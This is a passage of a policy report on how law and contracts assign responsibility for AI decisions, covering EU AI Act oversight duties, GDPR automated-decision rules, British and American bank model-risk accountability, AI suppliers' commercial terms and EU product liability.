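None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The 2026 amendments moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They moved the date for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed the postponements on delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

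The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect only if its design later changes significantly. Under the European Union's explanation of the rule, this exemption extends to every unit of the same type and model. If the developer lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, an employer that buys an identical copy in 2029 would also be exempt. This gives developers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, though the exemption may not last long in practice because hiring software changes often. Public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of the system's age.

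The AI literacy rule has applied to every AI system since February 2025, but it is now less strict. Originally, developers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support its development, and the new text states that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The amending regulation cites the burden on smaller firms as the reason for the change. Until December 2027, this is the only training duty the Act places on the recruiter's employer. After that, the stricter duty in Article 26, which the amendments did not change, will cover her as the overseer of a high-risk tool.

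Official guidance on good oversight is arriving slowly. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14, 25 and 26, but the draft it published in May 2026 covers only classification, and the Commission says the rest will come later. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, puts adoption of the final classification guidelines at the end of 2026. The final version will not bind courts. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*.

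The German standards body, DIN, published a draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October. It contains requirements and guidance for any sector, but DIN describes it as intended mainly for organisations that supply AI systems or put them into service. It may therefore give more detail on how to design the recruiter's screen than on how many files she should have to clear in an hour.

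### How adding a reviewer can change which rules apply

The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because a person at the end of the process does not change what the tool is for (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). For employers, this means a tool that materially influences hiring can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision (Angene, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, 2026).

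Article 6(3) still exempts a tool from the category if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. Software that polishes the wording of a rejection the recruiter has already decided on would probably qualify. The scoring tool would not qualify, because scoring someone's fit for a job from personal data is profiling, and a system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The law firm Cuatrecasas also notes that under the draft, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation goes beyond preparation.

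A developer that claims the exemption must document its assessment before selling the tool and register the system in an EU database, though the 2026 amendments shortened the registration form. These rules reward a firm for giving the AI less to do, which is a better incentive than rewarding it for adding a person's signature.

The GDPR gives companies some incentive to have a person sign off on automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or done with the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention,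 state their view and contest the result.

These obligations do not apply if a recruiter takes a real part in every rejection, so even a hurried review is attractive to the company. At 12 seconds each, 300 files would take her an hour. Suppose the company instead let the tool reject applicants alone and offered human review on request. Five half-hour reviews would take two and a half hours. This would probably do those five applicants more good, but the company might have no legal basis for it. Under official guidance from 2018, automated sifting may be necessary for an employer with tens of thousands of applications, but this company has only 300.

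Under the same guidance, reviewers can't be tokens and should consider all the relevant data. Uber had deactivated drivers after automated systems signaled possible fraud. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar test to those decisions and found that the human role was little more than symbolic.

### The SCHUFA ruling and later tests of meaningful involvement

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person sign off. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but it gave her only general information, claiming trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score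 was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people would have no protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not be treated as having made a decision.

Under the ruling, how much the score determines the result matters more than who signs the decision. If the recruiter rejects nearly everyone below 50 and hardly ever departs from the ranking, her employer has a weak case that a person decided. But a high rate of agreement is not conclusive, and the court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. The case also involved two separate companies, each able to say the other was responsible, whereas a hiring tool's developer often processes data only on the employer's instructions. SCHUFA could plausibly apply to an employer that runs the tool and makes the decision itself, but that would extend the ruling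 beyond what the court decided.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result, and ministers can add detail through regulations. The Act also drops the general restriction on solely automated decisions, except those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. When a company makes other solely automated decisions, it must inform people, let them respond, and provide human intervention if they ask. A British employer therefore has less to gain from appointing a nominal reviewer, because it may lawfully admit that the decision is automated.

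California's privacy regulator defines the reviewer's job more exactly. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in matters such as employment, lending and healthcare. Firms already using such technology must comply from January 2027. Technology falls outside the rules only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the company must give notice, answer requests for information and, with exceptions, let people opt out.

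An earlier draft of the Californian rules would also have covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, so a company with a diligent recruiter could still have had duties to applicants if she relied on the score. The final rules dropped those words, and the company now has none of these duties if the recruiter meets the three conditions. This change made the reviewer far more valuable to firms. The conditions are good, but the company is the first to judge whether she meets them, and an applicant who never receives a notice has little reason to suspect a mistake.

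New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires bias audits only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, a condition the city's rules define narrowly. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Some of the rest may have broken the law and others may have decided that their recruiters' involvement put the tool outside it, but outsiders could not tell which.

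### American rules on jobs and health insurance

State employment laws differ mainly in whether they require a person to oversee AI decisions. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to tell workers about its use, but it does not require human review. An employer there could automate every rejection if the tool did not discriminate and the employer notified applicants.

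Colorado's 2024 AI act would have given rejected applicants a right to appeal after the decision, with human review if technically feasible. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters, so such a hiring tool would have been covered even if a recruiter approved the result. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026, and the act's terms remained in dispute, so the 2024 text is better evidence of what lawmakers wanted than of what Colorado employers must do today.

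A California law of September 2026 bans firing by AI alone. The ban has the same weakness as the word "solely" in the GDPR, because a manager who clicks "confirm" has taken part in the firing. The effect of such a law therefore depends on how much work it requires of the manager. An earlier bill, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have required a reviewer to collect and consider other information when an employer relied mainly on an automated system to fire someone, so rechecking the system's score would not have been enough.

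The EU's directive on platform work, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a person to decide whether to suspend or terminate a driver's or courier's account. The people who oversee the platform's automated systems must have authority to override them, and the directive protects these overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing so. The AI Act omits this protection, and none of the other employment rules described here directly addresses reviewers' fear of losing their jobs, which can discourage them from disagreeing with the system.

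Health insurance laws are stricter about who the reviewer must be. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may use AI in the process, but it cannot make the decision. A 2025 Texas law forbids firms that review claims for insurers from using an automated system to make such adverse decisions, even in part. Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgment.

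These states regulate only denials. This fits the economic theory, because an insurer loses money on a wrongful approval and so already has a reason to catch it, while the patient bears much of the loss from a wrongful denial. The reviewing doctor also has a licence to lose. But these laws set no minimum time per case, and a doctor with a queue of denials can sign off on them as mechanically as a recruiter can. Arizona requires the doctor to exercise independent judgment, but an inspector can only infer whether she did from her notes, her time per file and how often she disagrees.

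### Do oversight mandates legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, thinks these laws can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Reviewers defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often can't tell the two apart. Requiring oversight then makes things worse, because an agency can justify adopting a flawed system by saying a person will check it, and blame that person when it fails. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, similarly argues that there is no evidence that the oversight required by Article 14 works.

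Before a government agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. The evidence requirement could easily apply to companies too, though public review and approval would be harder to adapt.

Johann Laux accepts much of the diagnosis but does not conclude that oversight is a poor basis for law. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he assumes that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, and borrows from democratic government the practice of designing institutions around people who may fail. For example, overseers should have to justify their decisions, and others should be able to review those decisions. The recruiter's employer would monitor her performance as it monitors the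 tool's, because she can fail too.

On this view, a firm can test oversight, for example by inserting 20 good applicants with wrongly low scores into a month's files and counting how many the recruiter catches, much as Yin and colleagues propose with seeded errors. If she catches only two, the company does not have effective oversight, even if she has a training certificate. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the tool "effectively", and a developer with no test results would have trouble showing regulators that they can.

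The Act does not say how many of the 20 she must rescue. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists and experiments as ways for regulators to test oversight. A checklist is cheap, but a firm can pass it with oversight that does not work. An experiment measures whether the oversight works, but its results depend on the setting. It also costs more and may need repeating whenever the tool or the staff changes, so a company with one tool and four recruiters will want the checklist.

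Responsibility for the test is also unclear. Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), note that the Act asks developers to make overseers aware of automation bias, although awareness may not cure it and much of it is caused by conditions in the deployer's workplace. A developer could run a careful trial in which rested volunteers with ten minutes per file catch most of the errors, then sell the tool to an employer that allows 12 seconds per file. Only the employer can test the recruiter under her real workload, and Article 26 does not expressly require the employer to do so.

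Testing addresses the first half of Green's objection better than the second. A recruiter who corrects the scores of 18 of the 20 misjudged applicants has shown that she can fix errors caused by bad audio. That doesn't show whether a score computed from interview answers predicts job performance. If the score doesn't predict it, a company with excellent oversight will still choose its staff badly. Green's requirement that an institution first justify using the algorithm deals with this problem directly, but Article 27 doesn't require an ordinary private employer to complete even a written impact assessment.

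## Financial rules that make named managers answerable

British financial law, unlike the EU AI Act, makes a firm decide which of its managers answers for what. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank must tell its regulators in advance which executive runs each important part of the business. If the bank then breaks a rule, the regulators can fine or ban the responsible executive for failing to prevent it. The regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms. It contains no rules specific to AI.

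### How the British regime works

Two regulators enforce it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

Before someone takes one of the listed top jobs, the firm must obtain approval and submit a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out what that person is in charge of. Larger firms must also keep a map of how these statements fit together, so that every area has someone responsible for it. Firms must certify each year that staff below this level who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. One category covers people who approve or monitor trading algorithms, but there is no equivalent category for people who approve changes to a lending model.

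To penalise a manager under the *duty of responsibility*, a regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that she was a senior manager at the time, and that the breach happened in the area she managed. It must also show that she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament dropped an earlier plan that would have presumed managers responsible unless they proved otherwise. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, separate conduct rules require a senior manager to take reasonable steps to control her business effectively and, where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies, to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

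The statement of responsibilities therefore identifies the accountable manager, and the "reasonable steps" test determines whether that manager is penalized for the failure. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly managed its main supplier. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who buys a model from outside similarly depends on a supplier.

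### A lending model that changes every week

Suppose a British bank buys a credit-scoring model from a supplier that retrains it every Monday. One week's version stops counting a common type of debt, and the bank starts lending to people who can't afford the repayments. British lenders have to assess affordability, so the bank has broken a rule. The head of lending's statement of responsibilities covers consumer loans, so the breach is in her area, and the only open question is whether her precautions were reasonable.

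The head of lending might argue that technology belongs to the chief operating officer and risk controls to the chief risk officer. Addleshaw Goddard expects the chief operating officer to be the usual focus, since the regulators have declined to create a dedicated senior role for AI. But it doubts that a manager could escape her own responsibility by blaming colleagues in technology or risk. All three could be answerable for different failures: the chief operating officer for a contract that let the supplier change the model without notice, the chief risk officer for weak risk limits, and the head of lending for making loans without knowing that the model had changed.

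Her ordinary safeguards would be too slow. If missed payments take three months to appear, the supplier will have released about a dozen newer versions by then. An annual validation covers only one version in 52. To catch the error in time, the bank has to test each version before using it for any decisions. Every Monday, it could score the same 5,000 past applications with the old and new versions, and hold back any update that changes more than 100 results. If an update dropped a common type of debt from the calculation, approvals would probably jump in this test.

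The test is of little use if the bank can't refuse the update, so the contract has to let the bank delay a release and return to the previous version. The contract also has to require the supplier to notify the bank of changes. The FCA now recommends that firms seek such notice from important model suppliers, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The bank also needs someone on duty with the authority to refuse an update.

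The head of lending can arrange all this without understanding the model's mathematics, but she needs to know that the model changes every week. Her defence is weak if she approved the model based on the supplier's report on last year's version and never asked about updates. It is much stronger if the bank ran the test and the faulty version changed only 60 results, although the customers are no better off.

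Addleshaw Goddard gives a harder example. A manager approves an AI tool after a successful pilot, knowing it may behave unexpectedly and that the safeguards are imperfect. The tool cuts the average wait for an outcome from a month to two days. In 95 percent of cases customers get the same result as before, only faster, but in the other 5 percent the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but calls the matter arguable under the current rules.

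For 10,000 customers, that means 500 serious failures. Whether it was reasonable to approve the tool depends partly on whether the pilot was large enough to reveal that failure rate, and on whether she could have sent the riskiest cases to staff. The duty also covers breaches that continue, so a manager who suspends the tool after the first 20 failures is in a much better position than one who learns of all 500 in a quarterly report, even if both had equally good reasons to approve it.

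### The dispute over clearer rules

British MPs on the Treasury Committee took up this uncertainty in January 2026 in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). They concluded that the regulators and the Treasury were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. They asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. Witnesses had complained of "little practical clarity" about how existing rules applied, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026). The committee also heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque AI tools.

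In their replies, published in April and summarised by Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the authorities conceded little. The Treasury said existing rules require firms to manage technology risks, including those from AI. The Bank of England denied that it was waiting to see what happened, and cited the model risk principles it issued for banks in 2023. Under those principles, it already asks certain larger banks to name a senior manager with overall responsibility for managing model risk. The FCA relied on a 2024 statement of how its rules apply to AI, though it had agreed in March to publish examples of good and poor practice.

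Sheldon Mills then published a review for the FCA in July. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), no firm that took part argued for changing the senior managers' accountability model, but many were considering how to keep complying as their use of AI evolved. One of the review's seven recommendations was that the FCA should clarify how existing rules apply, including how managers can show they took reasonable steps as AI becomes more autonomous. The firms' support is only modest evidence that the model works, because they were talking to their own regulator and a company may be fairly comfortable with a rule whose penalties fall on individuals.

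The FCA published the promised examples on 19 October 2026 as *AI in financial services* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that they create no new requirements and cover tools that a firm buys as well as those it builds. Mondaq reports that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in their areas and to own its risks from the design stage. They don't need to be technical experts, but they must understand AI well enough to oversee and challenge its use.

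Some of the FCA's criticisms apply directly to the lending model. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes firms that deployed tools before deciding who could challenge them, and firms that relied on suppliers' assurances without testing them. The FCA also warned that manual review can create false comfort while the underlying problems remain, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). If the faulty version approved borrowers it should have refused, having a clerk sign off on each loan might only give the bank another reason not to fix the model.

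The main argument for leaving the rules general is that the technology changes faster than regulators can write rules for it. A detailed rule on annual validation would already be out of date for a model that changes every week. Linklaters (2026) adds that firms would in practice have to treat AI guidance as rules, on top of the many they already follow. Specific steps could also discourage managers from doing more than the rules list. De Chiara and colleagues' surgeon ran pointless checks when checking freed her from liability, and a manager with an official list might likewise complete it without considering other risks. Personal accountability has a further advantage, because a bank can plan for a fine more easily than an executive can plan for losing her career. Mills described this advantage as preventing firms from "internalising regulatory sanctions as a priced risk rather than a constraint".

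But under a general standard, a manager may learn what was reasonable only after something has failed, when the warning signs look obvious. Past enforcement cases mostly predate current AI. Addleshaw Goddard reports that fear of personal liability may be discouraging firms from adopting some tools, and customers lose out if those tools would have served them better. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) records that some in the industry called it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand, though the FCA regards understanding as a reasonable expectation. The industry's complaint is weak if the manager could have tested the tool or limited its use, but stronger if every available supplier refuses to disclose what she would need to judge it.

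TheCityUK, a financial services lobby group, reported in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that its members were divided. Some wanted non-binding worked examples, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a defined problem. The FCA's October publication is close to what the first group asked for. It makes it harder for managers to defend not knowing about a supplier's updates, but it does not specify how many tests would be enough to protect them. An enforcement case will probably clarify that more than further guidance would.

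The FCA also consulted on the option of making AI a prescribed responsibility that each firm must assign to one senior manager, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*. This would give regulators one person to contact, but it could also encourage the head of lending to treat her own model as somebody else's responsibility. Gaube and colleagues similarly feared that a second overseer would dilute responsibility.

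The regime may soon become less detailed for reasons unrelated to AI. A bill before Parliament would remove its more prescriptive requirements from statute, and Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) expected the bill to become law by the end of the year. The FCA has not softened its position on AI agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November the regulator reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers when they use agentic AI.

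### The three lines of defence

A senior manager can't test every update herself. Banks usually divide risk control among three lines of defence: the business unit that takes the risk, the risk and compliance staff who challenge it, and internal audit. For the lending model, they might divide the tasks as follows.

| Line | Who | Tasks for the lending model |
|---|---|---|
| First | The head of lending and her team | Decide which loans the model may approve, set the cutoff score, run the Monday test, track complaints and missed payments, suspend the model if needed |
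| Second | Model risk and compliance staff | Validate the model before its first use, set the limit on how many results an update may change, look for unfair patterns, block versions that fail |
| Third | Internal audit | Pick ten of the year's 52 updates, check that the team ran the tests and acted on failures, judge whether the second line's challenge was real, report to the board |

The second line can't fully validate the model 52 times a year either. It can do more good by examining the Monday test. A careful validator would ask whether the 5,000 past applications include enough self-employed borrowers, and whether a limit of 100 changed results could hide a serious error affecting only a small group.

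The main weakness of this structure is that a line may lack the skill to challenge the one before it. The lending team may rely on the supplier's technical report because nobody on the team can assess the model. A compliance officer who can't assess it either may confirm only that the report covers the required topics, and an auditor may confirm only that the compliance officer signed. The bank then has three approvals that all rest on the supplier's report.

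If each line independently missed half of all faulty updates, one in eight would get past all three. If the second and third lines just repeated the first line's judgment, half would get through, and the bank would be paying for two more departments without catching any more faulty updates. Real banks probably fall between these extremes.

The FCA wants compliance, risk and audit staff to have both the expertise to challenge AI and the authority to intervene. Expertise is expensive because people who can find the faults in a credit model can also earn a good salary building one. Authority is difficult because a validator who blocks Monday's update may delay loans that the head of lending has promised to deliver. If the head of lending outranks the validator, the validator needs a way to take the dispute to someone senior to both of them. A bank could test these staff with seeded errors too,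 by giving validators a version of the model with a known fault.

### American guidance after SR 26-2

American banking regulators have long called this kind of scrutiny "effective challenge". On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies that supervise banks replaced their main guidance on it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, supersedes both its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance and withdrew its examiners' handbook on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

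The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act if poor control of a model leads a bank to break a law or adopt unsafe or unsound practices.

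Under SR 26-2, people who provide effective challenge need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. The last requirement addresses the weakness in the three lines, because it rules out a validator who has the skill but no influence. The agencies care more about how rigorous a review is than where the reviewers sit on the organisation chart, so a bank does not need three separate departments. Internal audit should generally judge whether the bank's model controls work, without repeating the validation.

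The guidance also recommends identifying the individuals responsible for developing, validating and monitoring each model, and watching for conflicts of interest between their teams. Unlike SR 11-7, it does not set out duties for the board or senior management. American regulators can penalise individual bankers for unsafe practices, but federal law has no general equivalent of the British statement of responsibilities, which investigators can use to identify the head of lending. American investigators may first have to work out who was in charge.

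SR 26-2 recommends much of what a careful British manager would do with a purchased lending model. The bank should understand the model's design, data and performance, even if the supplier withholds the code. It should also compare the model's predictions with actual results and keep monitoring it. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank that urgently needs the model sooner should consider limiting its use or watching it more closely.

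SR 26-2 covers ordinary machine-learning models but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance could therefore cover only part of a single lending system. If a language model estimates an applicant's income from her bank statements and a statistical model uses that estimate to calculate a credit score, only the scoring model is covered, even though an error by the language model would also affect the loan. Because SR 26-2 is not binding, this matters less for legal liability than for which model the bank's validators think they have to examine.

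Generative and agentic AI remain regulated despite the exclusion. SR 26-2 tells banks to use their wider risk management and governance to decide what controls these systems need. Banks must still operate safely and soundly, and credit law still requires them to give refused applicants specific reasons. In June, Reuters reported that regulators were also applying their existing frameworks for supplier risk and consumer protection (CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). By October, examiners were asking whether people remained involved in key decisions and how banks could shut down autonomous systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

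In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future", but they do not appear to have done so by the end of November. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third agency behind SR 26-2, issued a request that mentions agentic AI, but that request concerned the agency's examinations of banks' information technology.

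The OCC has partly filled the gap on its own. On 4 November it published a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "super intelligence", which includes generative and agentic AI already in ordinary use. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, examiners may consider human approval for consequential decisions, clear accountability, and procedures to suspend a system or reverse its actions, among other things. The framework creates no new requirements and, as Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes, mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. A bank would still be unwise to ignore it, because its examiners may use it.

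### Singapore

Singapore's rules on naming responsible managers are less binding than Britain's. Since 2021, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, has called on firms in its guidelines to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions. Breaching the guidelines is not an offence, but how well a firm follows them can affect the regulator's assessment of the firm's risk.

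In November 2025 the regulator proposed separate guidelines on AI risk. They would make boards and senior management responsible for overseeing that risk and have firms keep an inventory of their AI systems. Unlike SR 26-2, the proposal covers generative AI and AI agents. The bank would apply the same guidelines to the language model that estimates an applicant's income and the model that scores her. It would already have named the executive in charge of lending.

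## How contracts, product liability and insurance divide responsibility

A bank that knows which executive answers for its lending model may still want someone else to pay when the model fails. It can try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract, or from its own insurer. The people harmed by the failure may also be able to sue the supplier directly, regardless of the contract's terms.

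### What suppliers require of their customers

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell to businesses on standard terms that make the customer responsible for checking outputs. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, the customer is "solely responsible" for how it uses the outputs and for evaluating their accuracy. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave the customer to decide where human review is appropriate and require the customer to warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

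Both companies have stricter rules for high-stakes uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions "without human review" in areas such as employment, credit, insurance and medicine. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before anyone relies or acts on it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, any licence the law requires, and authority to change the result. The customer must also tell the person affected that it used AI. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, also allowed automated decisions in areas such as employment only under human supervision.

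A recruiter who spends 12 seconds on each file arguably satisfies OpenAI's rule, which does not define review. She would probably fail Anthropic's test. Neither supplier is likely to find out how long she spends unless something goes wrong.

Anthropic has also changed whom it holds responsible. In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic told customers that "your business is responsible" for the accuracy of the information. Under the current text, the qualified person "remains responsible" for what the customer delivers or decides. The customer still signs the contract and owes any damages under it, so the new wording probably does not make a radiologist liable to anyone. But a hospital could cite that wording to blame her, even if the hospital had given her 40 scans an hour to read.

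OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy prohibited giving tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. OpenAI has since narrowed the rule to people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others. A company selling a legal chatbot must therefore involve a lawyer, but someone who asks ChatGPT about her own lease no longer has to.

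OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the user responsible for an AI agent's actions and for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Such oversight includes setting instructions and limits and reviewing what the agent does, much like the arrangement Baum and colleagues proposed for the research leader's correspondence. The standard is sensible but vague, and almost any oversight will look inadequate after an expensive mistake.

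The contracts also contain *indemnities*, promises to cover the other side's losses when a third party sues. The main terms compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of outputs | No promise, though the service should match its documentation | No promise |
| Most the supplier owes the customer | What the customer paid in the past 12 months, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Fees from the past 12 months, except for indemnities |
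| Lawsuits against the customer that the supplier covers | Intellectual property claims, with exceptions | Intellectual property claims, with exceptions |
| Lawsuits against the supplier that the customer covers | Claims about the customer's content or applications, or use that breaks the agreement | Claims about the customer's inputs, or use that breaks the usage policy |

An automated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* indicates that the version dated January 2026 kept OpenAI's 12-month cap.

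Copyright is the main exception to the suppliers' caution. If a business customer's paid use of the model leads to a copyright lawsuit, both companies will defend the customer and pay the damages without a cap. Google made a similar promise to its cloud customers in 2023. This division is reasonable because the suppliers chose the training data, and a customer can't easily tell whether a paragraph copies someone else's work. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that users of free versions generally do not get this protection.

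The exceptions can penalise customers for careful review. OpenAI's indemnity for outputs does not apply if the customer modified the output, or knew or should have known that it was likely to infringe. If a marketing manager corrects a false claim in an AI-drafted advertisement, her employer could therefore lose the indemnity. Anthropic excludes claims only to the extent that they arise from the customer's changes, which is fairer to someone who edits one sentence when the infringing text is in another.

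### Following a loss through the contract

Suppose the hiring company from the earlier examples ranks its 300 applicants with a general-purpose chatbot, bought under OpenAI's terms for $24,000 a year. The chatbot marks down applicants whose first language is not English, and the recruiter approves the rejections. Twenty applicants sue the company for discrimination. It settles with each of them for $20,000 and pays its lawyers $100,000, for a total loss of $500,000.

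The company then tries to recover this loss from the supplier. It must first identify a promise the supplier broke, which is difficult because the supplier never promised accurate or fair rankings. Even if it finds one, the supplier could argue that settlements with other people are indirect losses, which the contract mostly excludes. If the company wins that argument too, it can recover at most $24,000, less than 5 percent of its loss, unless the supplier was grossly negligent.

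Suppose the applicants also sue the supplier and win $200,000. The company may have to pay this too, because its indemnity covers claims related to "Customer Content", which OpenAI's version for American federal agencies defines as both inputs and outputs. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so the company's total would rise to $700,000 and the supplier would pay nothing. On a claim like this, the supplier's liability to the company is capped at a year's fees, but the company's liability to the supplier is unlimited.

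How carefully the recruiter worked makes little difference to this calculation, because an indemnity for claims about outputs applies whether or not she reviewed them. If nobody had reviewed the rejections, the company would also have broken the usage policy, which would give the supplier a second ground for indemnity and a reason to suspend the account. Review saves the company money mainly by preventing wrongful rejections.

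### The EU's new product liability rules

The applicants never agreed to the contract, so its cap does not limit what they can claim from the supplier. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes claims for injuries easier to win by making manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software on its own.

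Suppose a hospital pays €50,000 a year for a tool that drafts radiology reports. A draft omits a visible tumour, the radiologist signs it, and the delay in treatment causes the patient €600,000 of harm. The patient can sue the developer without showing that it did anything wrong, but she has to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

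A patient can rarely prove this without the developer's records. Once she presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's duty to design for human oversight could be such a requirement once it applies to medical devices in August 2028. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

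The radiologist's signature does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, because the directive does not allow a reduction when a third party's mistake contributed to the harm. The developer might still argue that the tool was not defective, since it only drafted reports for a doctor who was supposed to read the scan herself. The patient could answer that doctors foreseeably rely on such drafts, and courts must take foreseeable use into account. How much protection a developer gets from writing "for review by a qualified professional" in the manual will depend on which argument prevails.

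Developers also remain liable for defects that appear after the sale if those defects are caused by updates or continued learning under the developer's control. A company that substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's liability, much as it takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act.

No contract can reduce the patient's rights, but a contract can determine who bears the loss in the end. Anthropic's terms apply its liability cap to strict product liability as far as the law permits, which can affect the customer's claims but not the patient's. In the hospital example, the developer would pay the patient €600,000. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the developer for claims about outputs, the developer could demand the full amount from the hospital, although national courts may not enforce such a clause when the developer's own product was defective.

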